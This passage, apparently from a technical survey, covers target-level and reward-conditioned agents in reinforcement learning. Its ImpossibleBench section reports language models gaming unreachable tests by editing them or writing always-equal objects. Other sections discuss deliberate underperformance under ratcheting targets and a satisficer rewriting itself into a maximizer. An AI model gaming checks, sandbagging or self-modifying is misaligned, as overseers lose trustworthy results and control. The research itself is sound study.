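The prediction is 17.3 for $m=0.5$, 25.1 for $m=0.9$ and 27.7 for $m=0.99$. It never exceeds 28, because any higher prediction would overshoot every recorded return, so lowering it would reduce every error. Zhuang and colleagues prove that the prediction approaches the highest recorded return as $m$ approaches 1.

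Statisticians call this prediction an *expectile*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) notes that it is closely related to the quantile, which minimizes the same lopsided loss but with absolute error instead of squared error. The difference matters when good episodes are rare. If one episode in a hundred returns 28 and the rest return 0, the expectile for $m=0.99$ is 14, a return that no episode had. The quantile at a level slightly above 0.99 is 28.

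### The best return the data supports

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, turned the idea of predicting the best return into a general method with guarantees, called reinforced return-conditioned supervised learning. It has three steps:

1. Train a reward-conditioned policy on the record in the usual way.
2. Learn a function $f^*(s,h)$, the highest return-to-go in the record from state $s$ at step $h$.
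3. At every step of a new episode, request $f^*(s,h)$, whatever the agent has collected so far.

Suppose the orchard robot spends each of three days at a different tree. Each tree's yield depends only on the round, and the robot can change trees between rounds. The return-to-go is in parentheses.

| Tree | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (13) | 2 (4) | 2 (2) |
| B | 6 (16) | 8 (10) | 2 (2) |
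| C | 2 (14) | 4 (12) | 8 (8) |

With an ordinary countdown, the best request is 16, and the robot repeats the day at tree B. Liu's method requests the highest number in parentheses in each column, which is 16, then 12, then 8. The robot goes to B, then to C twice, and collects $6+4+8=18$ apples. Liu and colleagues prove that in deterministic tasks this method does at least as well as any request that follows the countdown and stays within the record.

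It still falls short of the best combination, A then B then C, which yields 25 apples. The labels don't show this because tree A's label in round 1 assumes that the robot stays at A. Liu and colleagues fix this by relabeling the record from the last round to the first. Each new label is the round's yield plus either the best old label or the same day's new label for the next round, whichever is larger. One pass raises the robot's total to 22 apples and a second raises it to 25. In general, a deterministic task with $H$ steps needs at most $H-1$ passes to reach the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

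For larger tasks, a network has to estimate $f^*$. Liu and colleagues prefer quantiles to expectiles for this because a quantile can recover the best return exactly. Suppose that at least a share $c$ of the episodes through each state achieve the best return from there. In a deterministic task without ties, a quantile level above $1-c/2$ then recovers that return, given enough data. In their simulated maze, the right level depended on how rare good episodes were. When 10 percent of the paths led to the goal, a level of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed; when 1 percent did, 0.99 worked and 0.90 failed.

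They also compared estimated targets with fixed ones on nine datasets from simulated walking robots. The fixed targets lay 70, 90 or 110 percent of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. All agents used the same simple reward-conditioned network. Scores are scaled so that 100 is expert performance.

| Dataset | 70% | 90% | 110% | Expectile | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
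| Halfcheetah, medium-replay | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 | 101.0 | 105.2 |
| Average of all nine | 54.5 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 65.3 | 66.9 |

Raising the target cut the score sharply on the first two datasets and increased it by more than half on the third, which is good evidence for estimating targets separately for each task. Estimated targets helped the Decision Transformer much less, raising its average only from 74.7 to about 76.4. Its designers had already chosen a target for each robot.

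The highest recorded return is a poor guide when returns depend partly on luck. Suppose the robot can choose between a method that always yields 8 apples and one that yields 12 or 0 with equal probability. The highest recorded return is 12, so the robot requests 12, chooses the gamble and averages 6. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in random environments the resulting policy can be arbitrarily far from the best.

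A flawed reward causes a similar problem, because the highest recorded return may come from an exploit. A developer could set the target at a lower quantile, such as the 80th percentile of episode returns. But Liu and colleagues chose their settings to get high returns, so their results don't show whether a lower quantile would reduce such exploits.

### Targets that follow experience

An agent with neither demonstrations nor a record can adjust its target as it goes, as Simon's house seller did. The economist Reinhard Selten extended this idea in *aspiration adaptation theory*, which covers decisions with several goals that people don't combine into one score. The decision maker sets a level for each goal, raises the level of the most urgent goal when possible, and lowers the level of a less important goal when the levels can't all be met.

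People seem to work this way. In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, Rosenfeld and Kraus studied more than a hundred agents that people had programmed to solve problems with one or two variables. The overwhelming majority used strategies based on bounded rationality, although the programmers could have implemented optimal solutions. In *Modeling agents based on aspiration adaptation theory* (2012), they also found elements of Selten's theory in negotiations over five and six issues. These studies describe how people choose levels but don't show that the levels are good.

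Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) analyzed what happens when two such players meet repeatedly. Each player repeats an action that paid at least the aspiration level. Otherwise the player may switch, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, uses the same model and gives the rule for updating the level $A_t$ after a payoff $r_t$:

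$$A_{t+1}=\lambda A_t+(1-\lambda)\,r_t .$$

With $\lambda=0.8$, an aspiration of 10 falls to 9 after a payoff of 5. The level also occasionally changes at random, which economists call a *tremble*.

Trembles matter because an aspiration level that only follows past payoffs can settle at almost any value. In Napel's game, one player offers either an equal split of 2 each or a split of 3 to 1. The other can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing. Without trembles, both players' aspirations may sink to zero, and they then remain stuck with nothing because a payoff of zero satisfies them.

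A tremble can raise one player's aspiration above zero. That player becomes dissatisfied and may switch to an action that pays both players more. The reverse change is unlikely if aspirations adapt slowly, since they would have to sink for a very long time before both players accepted nothing. In a simulation with $\lambda=0.8$ and a tremble about once every 20 rounds, the players received nothing in only 1.5 percent of rounds. Ray and colleagues prove a similar result for games that include the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. With slow updating and rare trembles, the players cooperate most of the time.

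For a single agent, this suggests occasionally trying a higher target, in case the current one reflects only what the agent is used to. This is sensible when the reward is sound, but if the reward is flawed, each increase also gives the agent a chance to discover an exploit.

### A baseline is not a target

Developers of language models already estimate a value for every prompt, but this value is a *baseline* rather than a target. For example, the variant of GRPO in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) subtracts the average reward of several answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward. This changes how noisy training is, but not which policy is best.

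To see why, let $b$ be a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer. Training moves the policy along the average of reward times $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. The baseline's contribution to this average is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. (A group average includes the answer itself, which makes the average update slightly smaller but leaves its direction unchanged.) The same number has a very different effect as a target, as this comparison shows for a value of 6.

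| Score | Score minus baseline | Minus the squared distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | −4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | −4 |
| 10 | 4 | −16 |

Training favors the answer that scores 10 when 6 is the baseline, but that answer is the worst of the four when 6 is the target.

Some methods estimate the best attainable value instead of the average. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, sample $N=8$ answers to each prompt from the reference model before training and compute

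$$\hat V^*(x)=\beta\,\ln\!\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,r(x,y_i)/\beta}\Big).$$

The formula estimates the highest value of reward minus KL penalty that any policy can reach on the prompt. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) explains that it gives the average reward when $\beta$ is very large and the highest sampled reward when $\beta$ is close to 0. If two of eight answers are correct, the estimate is 0.48 with $\beta=0.5$ and 0.86 with $\beta=0.1$, compared with an average of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.

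Brantley and colleagues subtract this estimate from the reward, and the best policy is still the one that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. They used $\beta=0.5$ for the estimate but 0.001 for training, so the value they subtracted differed from the one in the theory, but their models were still about as accurate as those trained with PPO and GRPO. An error in a target would probably matter more, because it would change which answers training favors.

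A developer could use the same estimate in a target-matching loss. It would be least informative when all eight answers fail, because the estimate is then 0 for any $\beta$, whether the problem is impossible or just hard. Brantley and colleagues can drop such prompts from training, but a deployed agent may have to attempt them.

In the saturating reward of Fu and colleagues, the reference answer's score acts partly as a baseline and partly as a target. Because the reward levels off, the reference score determines the point above which higher scores add little reward. If the reward didn't level off, subtracting the reference score would change nothing. When the reference answer scores well below the model's usual level, an ordinary answer already earns nearly the full reward, so training does little to improve the model.

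### Targets that are too low or too high

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if a Decision Transformer's target is too low, the agent may imitate mediocre episodes, and if it is too high, it falls outside the training data. Setting the target too low wastes ability, but someone can notice this and raise it. Setting it too high is more worrying when the reward has flaws, because cheating may be the only way to reach the target.

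Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured what language models do with goals they can't reach honestly. They took programming tasks with automatic tests and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, they changed one expected result, so that a test might require 5 where the instructions imply 4. In the other, they kept the correct test and added a copy that contradicted it. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed must have cheated.

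The models, all from 2025, cheated often on SWE-bench tasks, which involve real software with many files. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks with one altered result and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 percent of short, single-file problems with one altered result. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote objects that count as equal to anything, or programs that return a different answer when called a second time.

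Zhong and colleagues then found that the wording of the instructions strongly affected cheating on the short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of them under loose instructions, and on 1 percent when told to stop and explain any flawed test. Under the same strict instructions, the model o3 cheated on 33 percent. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent, while honest performance on the original tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent.

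The change most relevant to targets let the models submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the task. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this reduced cheating from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, with a fairly small drop in performance on the original tasks. Cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 fell much less.

The experiment shows that an unreachable goal can lead models to cheat even when they are explicitly told not to. A satisficer that must pass every test is in the same position. The way out of an unreachable goal works like Simon's falling aspiration level, except that a person decides whether to lower it. An agent with estimated targets needs something similar, since some of the estimates will be too high. The experiment doesn't measure how often training toward estimated targets would lead to cheating, because these models were not trained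 that way.

### Why an agent might hold back

If the target is based on the agent's own past results, doing well now raises later targets. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes this as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A factory that beats its plan earns a bonus but gets a more ambitious plan next time, so its manager has a reason to produce less than the factory could.

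A simple calculation shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose the manager earns 1 for each unit above the target. Each year, the target moves a share $k$ of the way toward the latest output, and the manager values next year's money at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's. One extra unit now raises the next target by $k$, the one after by $k(1-k)$, and so on. Its total value to the manager is

$$1-\delta k-\delta^2k(1-k)-\dots=\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta+\delta k}.$$

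With $k=0.5$ and $\delta=0.9$, the extra unit is worth only 0.18. If the target never moved, it would be worth 1.

Real managers may respond less than this. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) analyzed nine annual surveys of high-level managers. Targets rose after good performance, but the managers then found their new targets easier to meet. Matějka and colleagues therefore reject the idea that rising targets undermined these managers' incentives. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, so firms may be rewarding good managers by not raising targets as far as they could.

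An AI agent has a reason to hold back only if later targets affect what it optimizes. Ordinary training scores each episode separately, so the agent gains nothing by making a future target easier. The agent may hold back if training adds up rewards across several changes of target, or if the agent plans that far ahead. Even then, an agent that gets full reward for matching any target loses nothing when the target rises, unless higher targets are harder to hit.

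The usual remedy is to take the target from someone else's results. A five-year study of a large travel company, described by the business school IESE, concluded that targets based on comparable peers work better than targets based only on a person's own past. Like peers' results, human demonstrations and a fixed record of old episodes have the advantage that the agent can't change them. Copies of the same agent make poor peers because if they all learn to hold back, their results will agree and the target will stay low.

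## Can a trained agent reach the level it is asked for?

SatisfIA's planner hits its target on average because it has a correct world model, but most agents must learn the results of their actions from experience. Some learn to predict the return that follows each action, then choose actions whose predicted return matches the target. Reward-conditioned policies instead copy the actions taken in past episodes that had the requested return. Both kinds of agent often miss the target, for different reasons.

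### Aiming between the best and the worst action

*Q-learning* is a standard method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return the agent will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the agent moves this estimate toward the reward $r$ it received plus the best estimate in the next state $s'$:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(y-Q(s,a)\big),\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

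Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the move and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. An ordinary agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. In larger tasks, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

In 2023, a small team working with Heitzig adapted this method to targets, mostly during a two-month internship. In the simplest form of their aspiration-based Q-learning, the agent always aims at a fixed height $\lambda$ between its worst and best options. If its estimates run from 2 to 6 and $\lambda=0.75$, it aims for 5 by randomizing between the actions with the nearest estimates above and below 5. The update changes to match:

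$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\min_{a'}Q(s',a')+\lambda\big(\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and with $\lambda=0$ the agent minimizes its return. Another intern proved that the estimates converge for every $\lambda$.

A user can't predict the agent's average return from $\lambda$ alone. If actions affect only the immediate reward, as with a row of slot machines, the average return rises linearly with $\lambda$. Otherwise the relationship depends on the task. In one small environment, the agent first chooses whether to enter a second state, and there it chooses whether to collect 20 points. It makes the profitable choice with probability $\lambda$ each time, so its average return is $20\lambda^2$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 therefore gives an average of 5 points rather than 10, and averaging 10 requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.71. A developer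 could measure how the return varies with $\lambda$, but would have to do so again for every new task.

A fixed $\lambda$ can also make the agent needlessly random, like the shopper who bought an apple with probability one half on each of two days instead of buying exactly one.

### Subtracting and rescaling

The team's next agent took an actual return as its target and subtracted each reward it received from that target, as the Decision Transformer does. This fails when the agent can no longer reach the remaining target. Suppose the target is 10 and the first action has two equally likely results. In one, the agent receives 15 points. Its remaining target is −5, but it has no way to lose points, so it finishes with 15. In the other, it receives 1 point, aims for 9 more and finishes with 10. Its average is 12.5. To average 10, it would have to finish with 5 points in the second case, but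 there it still aims for a total of 10.

The team therefore tried rescaling, which SatisfIA's planner also used later. The planner computes the limits of each action's interval from its world model, but this agent has to learn similar limits from experience. It learns them as two estimates for each action, in addition to the usual one. If all three estimates are exact, the agent meets its target on average.

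Learned estimates are not exact. In tests with neural networks, rescaling was less stable than subtraction, even though subtraction has no such guarantee. In one test, a slot-machine task with several rounds, the agent's estimates were far too low early in training, so almost any target seemed out of reach. Whatever its target, the agent began each episode by maximizing and overshot. It later learned to compensate for the overshoot by avoiding reward toward the end of the episode, which eventually brought its average return close to the target.

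The team then combined the two rules, using a setting that ranged from pure subtraction to pure rescaling. They scored each combination on ten targets. The agent did well only when the setting was close to pure subtraction.

### Why a target needs better estimates than a maximum

An agent that aims for a target level needs accurate estimates of what its actions are worth, whereas a maximizer only needs to rank them correctly. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 12 points, but the agent estimates them at 2 and 6. A maximizer still picks the better action, because halving both values doesn't change their order. An agent with a target of 6 picks the same action, because its estimate matches the target, but gets 12 points.

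Subtraction tolerated estimation errors better than rescaling did. An agent that underestimates how much reward its actions will bring collects too much at first, but it can stop collecting as its remaining target falls. Rescaling relies on three estimates at every step, and these also depend on one another during training.

A later version of the algorithm supports this diagnosis. The team trained a high and a low set of estimates separately, each with its own fixed $\lambda$, and used them as limits for the target, which also let them change the target without retraining. In the slot-machine task and a simple boat race on a grid, both underlying policies had settled after 100,000 steps, but their estimates were still too low. Training for a million steps did not improve subtraction. Rescaling improved until it matched subtraction, even though the policies had stopped changing long before.

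The method did poorly on another grid, where the agent has to find the exit of an empty room. The team suspected, but didn't test, that the two sets of estimates came from different parts of the room, because the low policy stayed in a corner while the high one headed for the exit. They also had no time to tune the learning algorithm, which was unstable on this grid even when maximizing reward. The failures are therefore weak evidence against learning with targets in general. The point about rankings and values is more robust, because it follows from what each kind of agent has to compute.

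### How luck misleads a reward-conditioned policy

A reward-conditioned policy avoids learned estimates because its labels are returns that past episodes achieved. But an episode can achieve a return by luck, as when a request for 12 apples led the orchard robot to gamble and average 6. For a worse case, suppose one action always yields a reward of 5, while another yields 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. A request for 10 then makes the policy choose the second action, which averages 1.

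With unlimited data, the policy follows Russo's formula for imitating successes, except that success now means getting exactly the requested return.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same rule to several kinds of return at once, so that a user can steer the agent by setting a value for each. The rule asks how likely the return is after each action, and never what the action pays on average. If the record contains both actions equally often, it gives these results:

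| Request | Action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamble | 1 |
| 5 | Certain payment | 5 |
| 10 | Gamble | 1 |

Asking for more than 5 therefore brings less, and collecting more episodes doesn't help.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, gave an early account of this problem. Their smallest task has three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the record contains all three actions equally often, a third of the episodes that returned 1 took this gamble. A policy that receives a request for 1 therefore averages

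$$\tfrac13\times(-2.5)+\tfrac23\times 1\approx-0.17,$$

although it could have had 1 every time.

They also proved that, in general, a reward-conditioned policy can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an episode achieved it reveals nothing extra about how chance events turned out. In the invented example, the goal "the agent took the certain payment" meets this condition, but a return of 10 does not, because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

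Their method, ESPER, replaces the labels accordingly:

1. A network sorts past episodes into clusters. Training rewards it if the clusters help to predict the agent's actions, and penalizes it if they help to predict the environment's responses.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. An ordinary reward-conditioned policy trains on these averages instead of the returns.

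In the invented example, ESPER should give every gamble the label 1 and every certain payment the label 5. An agent asked for 1 then gets 1 on average, and an agent asked for 5 gets 5. No episode is labeled 10, which is correct because no policy averages 10.

Paster and colleagues compared three methods on their small task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20 percent chance of neglecting the rightmost column, so a reckless strategy sometimes wins. In a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the agent gets 1 point if it makes a tile worth 128. The table shows the best average return of each method, out of a possible 1.

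| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives a much lower figure for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, at most 0.2. ESPER also followed requests more closely. In the game 2048, users could set its win rate anywhere from 30 to 80 percent. The Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million frames of data than with 250,000, as the theory predicts.

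ESPER has its own drawbacks. It needs a fairly good model of how the environment responds, although reward-conditioned policies were supposed to work without one. Its clusters can also vary between training runs.

### When asking for a return works

The results of the original Decision Transformer looked good partly because its tasks involved little luck. Simulated robots and Atari games are nearly deterministic. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how much this matters. They assume unlimited data and three conditions:

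- At least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes from each starting state got exactly the requested return.
- Each action has a predictable result, except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The request counts down by exactly the reward received.

If a task has $H$ steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy's average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2 .$$

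In a fully deterministic task, $\epsilon$ is 0 and there is no shortfall. But the limit on the shortfall rises quickly with $\epsilon$. In a ten-step task where a tenth of the episodes got the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10 with one surprise in a thousand actions. With one in a hundred, the limit is 12 points, which is more than the maximum return, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

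The theorem limits only how far the policy can fall short of the requested return. Someone who wants an agent to stop at a level also needs to know how far it might overshoot. In a deterministic task it shouldn't overshoot, because every action it copies comes from an episode that ended with exactly the requested return. In a task with randomness it can, as in the invented example, where an agent asked for a return of 0 gets 1 on average.

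Choosing a more sensible request fixes the invented example but doesn't always help. Suppose every episode pays either 0 or 1. One action succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, but the record contains the better action only a tenth of the time. Successful episodes then come equally often from both actions:

$$0.1\times0.9=0.9\times0.1 .$$

A request for 1 makes the policy choose between the two actions at random, which gives an average of 0.5. A request for 0 does worse, and no request reaches the 0.9 that the better action gives.

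Even deterministic tasks can be hard when good episodes are rare. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent first chooses between a good place, where one action gives a reward of 1 each time, and a poorer place, where one action gives 0.5. The recorded agent took the rewarded action only a tenth of the time in the good place and half the time in the poorer one. So among episodes that returned 3, about 16 times as many went to the poorer place as to the good one. To make the policy prefer the good place, a user would have to request more than half the maximum return. In a task of 20 steps, at most one recorded episode in 10 billion returned that much.

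This is a serious obstacle for a user who wants the maximum, but it hardly matters to one who wants 3 points, because the policy can collect 3 points in either place and the record has far more examples of that score. Modest requests are easier in this respect because ordinary behavior often produces modest returns.

In practice, agents learn from a finite number of examples, which adds a further error. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive an upper bound on this error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. They conclude that these policies are an excellent practical choice for nearly deterministic tasks with good data, but are unlikely to be a general solution.

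A trained agent can still come close to the requested level when its environment is somewhat random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulates a shop that sets prices for 30 perishable items over 20 periods with random demand. After training on 500 episodes, a Decision Transformer and a simpler reward-conditioned network were each asked for a return of about 184. Both delivered between 185 and 187, which was 96.3 percent of the optimal return for the Decision Transformer and 97.0 percent for the simpler network.

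A network that imitated the recorded pricing without any request also earned about 186, so this result is weak evidence of calibration. The recorded pricing was already close to optimal, so the request could make little difference. When Rawat made the recorded prices almost random, both reward-conditioned policies dropped to 86 percent of the optimum, while plain imitation stayed at about 95 percent or higher.

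### Imitating success without counting on luck

Success conditioning, the cautious method of imitating only the successes, can make safer use of the same record. Russo proves that exact imitation never lowers the success rate, even when the task is random. Imitating the episodes that returned 10 is still a disaster in the invented example, because "returned 10" is a poor definition of success for someone who wants a high average.

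Russo describes a definition that preserves the average. Scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then label each episode a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. In the example, the certain payment succeeds half the time and the gamble a tenth of the time. If the record contains both equally often, five sixths of the successes come from the certain payment. The new policy averages

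$$\tfrac56\times5+\tfrac16\times1\approx4.33,$$

compared with 3 for the record.

Russo measures how much the choice of action matters by the *action-influence*:

$$\mathcal I(s)=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of success rates across actions}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2 .$$

Here the success rates are 0.5 and 0.1, so their average is 0.3, their standard deviation is 0.2 and the influence is 0.44. The success rate rises by the same proportion, 44 percent. The chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one, is also 0.44. In tasks with many steps, the gain from each state is at least as large as the influence there.

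This equality is useful because developers can measure how far a policy has moved without running it, using the successful episodes they already have. If the policy has barely moved, the improvement is probably small too.

A similar formula shows the effect of a bad definition of success. The immediate gain from any definition equals the gain from the faithful one multiplied by two factors: how sharply the definition separates the actions, relative to the faithful one, and the correlation between its ranking and the true one. "Returned 10" separates the two actions 1.5 times as sharply, but with a correlation of −1. It therefore lowers the average from 3 to 1, a drop 1.5 times as large as the gain from the faithful definition.

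Language models avoid part of the luck problem because each word a model writes is added to the text, with no randomness from the environment. Russo shows that in such cases, if the training loss is within $\Delta$ of the best possible, the success rate is within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the ideal policy's. For example, an excess loss of 0.02 means the success rate is within 10 percentage points of the ideal. Chance events return when a model calls outside tools or talks with people.

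### Making the return follow the request

*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) defines an agent's error on a single decision as the mismatch between the request and the expected return of the chosen action. Using the expected return keeps luck out of the measure. A request is feasible if some action's expected return matches it or comes arbitrarily close. This is stricter than the feasibility interval because it doesn't allow random mixing of actions. If the only two actions have expected returns of 1 and 5, a request for 3 is infeasible, although an agent could average 3 by tossing a coin to choose between them.

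Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured the error over whole episodes. They trained agents on nine records of simulated walking robots, then requested returns from a random policy's level to an expert's, in steps of 100 points of raw reward, with 30 episodes for each request. They calculated the error as the root mean square gap between the requested and delivered scores, on a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the expert 100.

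Earlier methods did poorly. On the medium-quality record of a robot called HalfCheetah, the request made almost no difference to the Decision Transformer's score. Its gap was 29.2. An agent that ignored every request and always scored 43, about what the Decision Transformer scores there, would have a gap of about 30.

Their own method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a rule to the Decision Transformer's training: a higher request must not lead to a worse action. To judge actions, it uses a *critic*, a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$ as in Q-learning. Each training step works as follows:

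1. The policy predicts an action $\hat a$ for the recorded return-to-go.
2. The program adds a random amount $\delta$ to the request, and the policy predicts another action, $\hat a^{\delta}$.
3. If the request went up but the critic's estimate went down, or the reverse, the policy pays a penalty of $|Q(s,\hat a^{\delta})-Q(s,\hat a)|$. If the order is right, it pays nothing.
4. The policy also pays the usual penalty for predicting the recorded action wrongly.

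The table gives the gap for some of the records. RADT is an earlier method that changes the network so that the request has more influence on its output. QT pushes the policy toward actions with high estimates.

| Record | Decision Transformer | RADT | QT | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
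| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 10.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 18.9 | 10.2 | 63.7 | 6.8 |
| Average of all nine | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

Q-ALIGN DT more than halved the Decision Transformer's average gap between requested and achieved scores, although RADT did better on two of the nine records. QT scores high whether users ask for high or low scores.

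Yang and Zhang also added a network layer that combines information from neighboring time steps. This layer alone reduced the average gap from 21.4 to 19.3, while the ordering penalty alone reduced it to 12.8, so the penalty accounts for most of the improvement.

The method avoids the problem that affected aspiration-based Q-learning. The critic only has to rank actions correctly, because the penalty disappears once the order is right. The levels come from the recorded returns, which are exact. To test this, Yang and Zhang added random noise to the critic's estimates during training. Heavy noise lowered the best score only from 65.5 to 63.4 on one robot and from 95.1 to 90.7 on another. They didn't report how the noise affected the gap, which would have been more relevant.

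When training emphasized the order more, by also rewarding the policy for increasing differences that were already in the right direction, the best score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on one robot and from 95.1 to 14.3 on another.

The theoretical explanation is that the ordering rule leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the right one is easier to learn. With one state, ten possible requests and ten actions, there are 10 billion ways to assign actions to requests, but only 92,378 keep the order. However, the known limit on the error depends on the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of policies, so the limit falls by only about 16 percent. This is much less than the measured improvement, so the theory is best read as an intuition.

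### Requests that are very low or very high

Anyone who wants a moderate agent will make many low requests, and an agent needs skill to meet even these. Yang and Zhang normally keep training the critic on what the policy would do if the request were higher by a fixed amount. When they froze the critic instead, the gap between requested and actual return on the medium-quality records rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase came from low requests, where the robot often fell over in its first few steps and ended with a return near zero. A critic trained only on mediocre behavior apparently can't distinguish walking slowly from falling down.

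High requests fail differently. Yang and Zhang prove that as the request grows without limit, Q-ALIGN DT takes whatever action the critic rates highest, provided the record covers every action. They present this as a strength because the agent acts sensibly rather than erratically. But it also means that a user who asks for far too much gets an agent that maximizes a learned estimate, errors included. Chen and colleagues had hoped that the Decision Transformer would avoid this. Rawat notes that training puts no constraint on what a plain reward-conditioned policy does when the request is far above anything in the record.

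Most of the remaining gap on HalfCheetah may come from requests that are out of reach. Q-ALIGN DT's best score is 57.1 on the medium-replay record and 65.3 on the medium one. An agent that met every request up to those scores exactly, and delivered its best score when asked for more, would have gaps of about 16.3 and 11.8. The measured gaps are 17.8 and 12.4, so Q-ALIGN DT may be following feasible requests quite closely. An average over all requests hides this, so reporting the gap separately for feasible requests would be more informative.

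Yang and Zhang also tested whether the requested return alone could make an agent trained to run fast hold a given speed between 0 and 3. They tried 40 requests at each end of this range, kept the best one for each, and interpolated linearly to get requests for the speeds in between. The agent lost 142 points over 200 steps, so its speed was off by at most about 0.7 per step on average. The Decision Transformer lost 765 points. An agent trained on the speed task itself lost 39 when it could also see short expert examples.

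They then asked for speeds from 4 to 10, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Q-ALIGN DT lost 1,638 points on average, compared with 2,543 for the Decision Transformer, but RADT did better at speeds of 6, 7 and 8. The requested speeds are beyond the benchmark's usual range but not clearly beyond the training data, which came from robots that could run faster than 10. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent can meet requests for returns that nobody has recorded.

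The critic is also less reliable when rewards are rare. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with actual returns for one walking robot, but 0.26 in a maze where the agent gets a reward only at the goal. Yang and Zhang report the gap only for the walking robots.

None of these tests involves much luck, so they don't show whether Q-ALIGN DT would avoid the gamble in the invented example. In principle it might. The policy learns from the recorded returns to gamble when the request is 10, but an accurate critic rates the gamble at 1 and the certain payment at 5. Raising the request from 5 to 10 would therefore lead to a worse action, and the penalty would push the policy back toward the certain payment. The user would get 5, the most any policy can average, instead of the 10 requested.

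## Does an agent with a modest target use modest means?

An agent can deliver exactly the return its user requested and still do a lot of damage. For example, an orchard robot that cuts down a tree with 15 percent probability and otherwise stands idle averages the 6 apples its owner asked for. The target limits only the result, so any limit on the means has to come from something else. Some writers argue that a modest goal can even push an agent toward extreme means.

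### Becoming a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer whose utility $U$ is the number of paperclips it makes and whose level is 9 in expectation. The agent is content once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. Suppose it can also rewrite its own code. Armstrong points out that, in general,

$$\mathbb E[U\mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ is at work}]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[U\mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ is at work}],$$

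because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected $U$ and a satisficer sometimes takes another. Whatever plan the satisficer has for reaching 9, it would do at least as well by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier route. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers manage to forbid every version of this trick.

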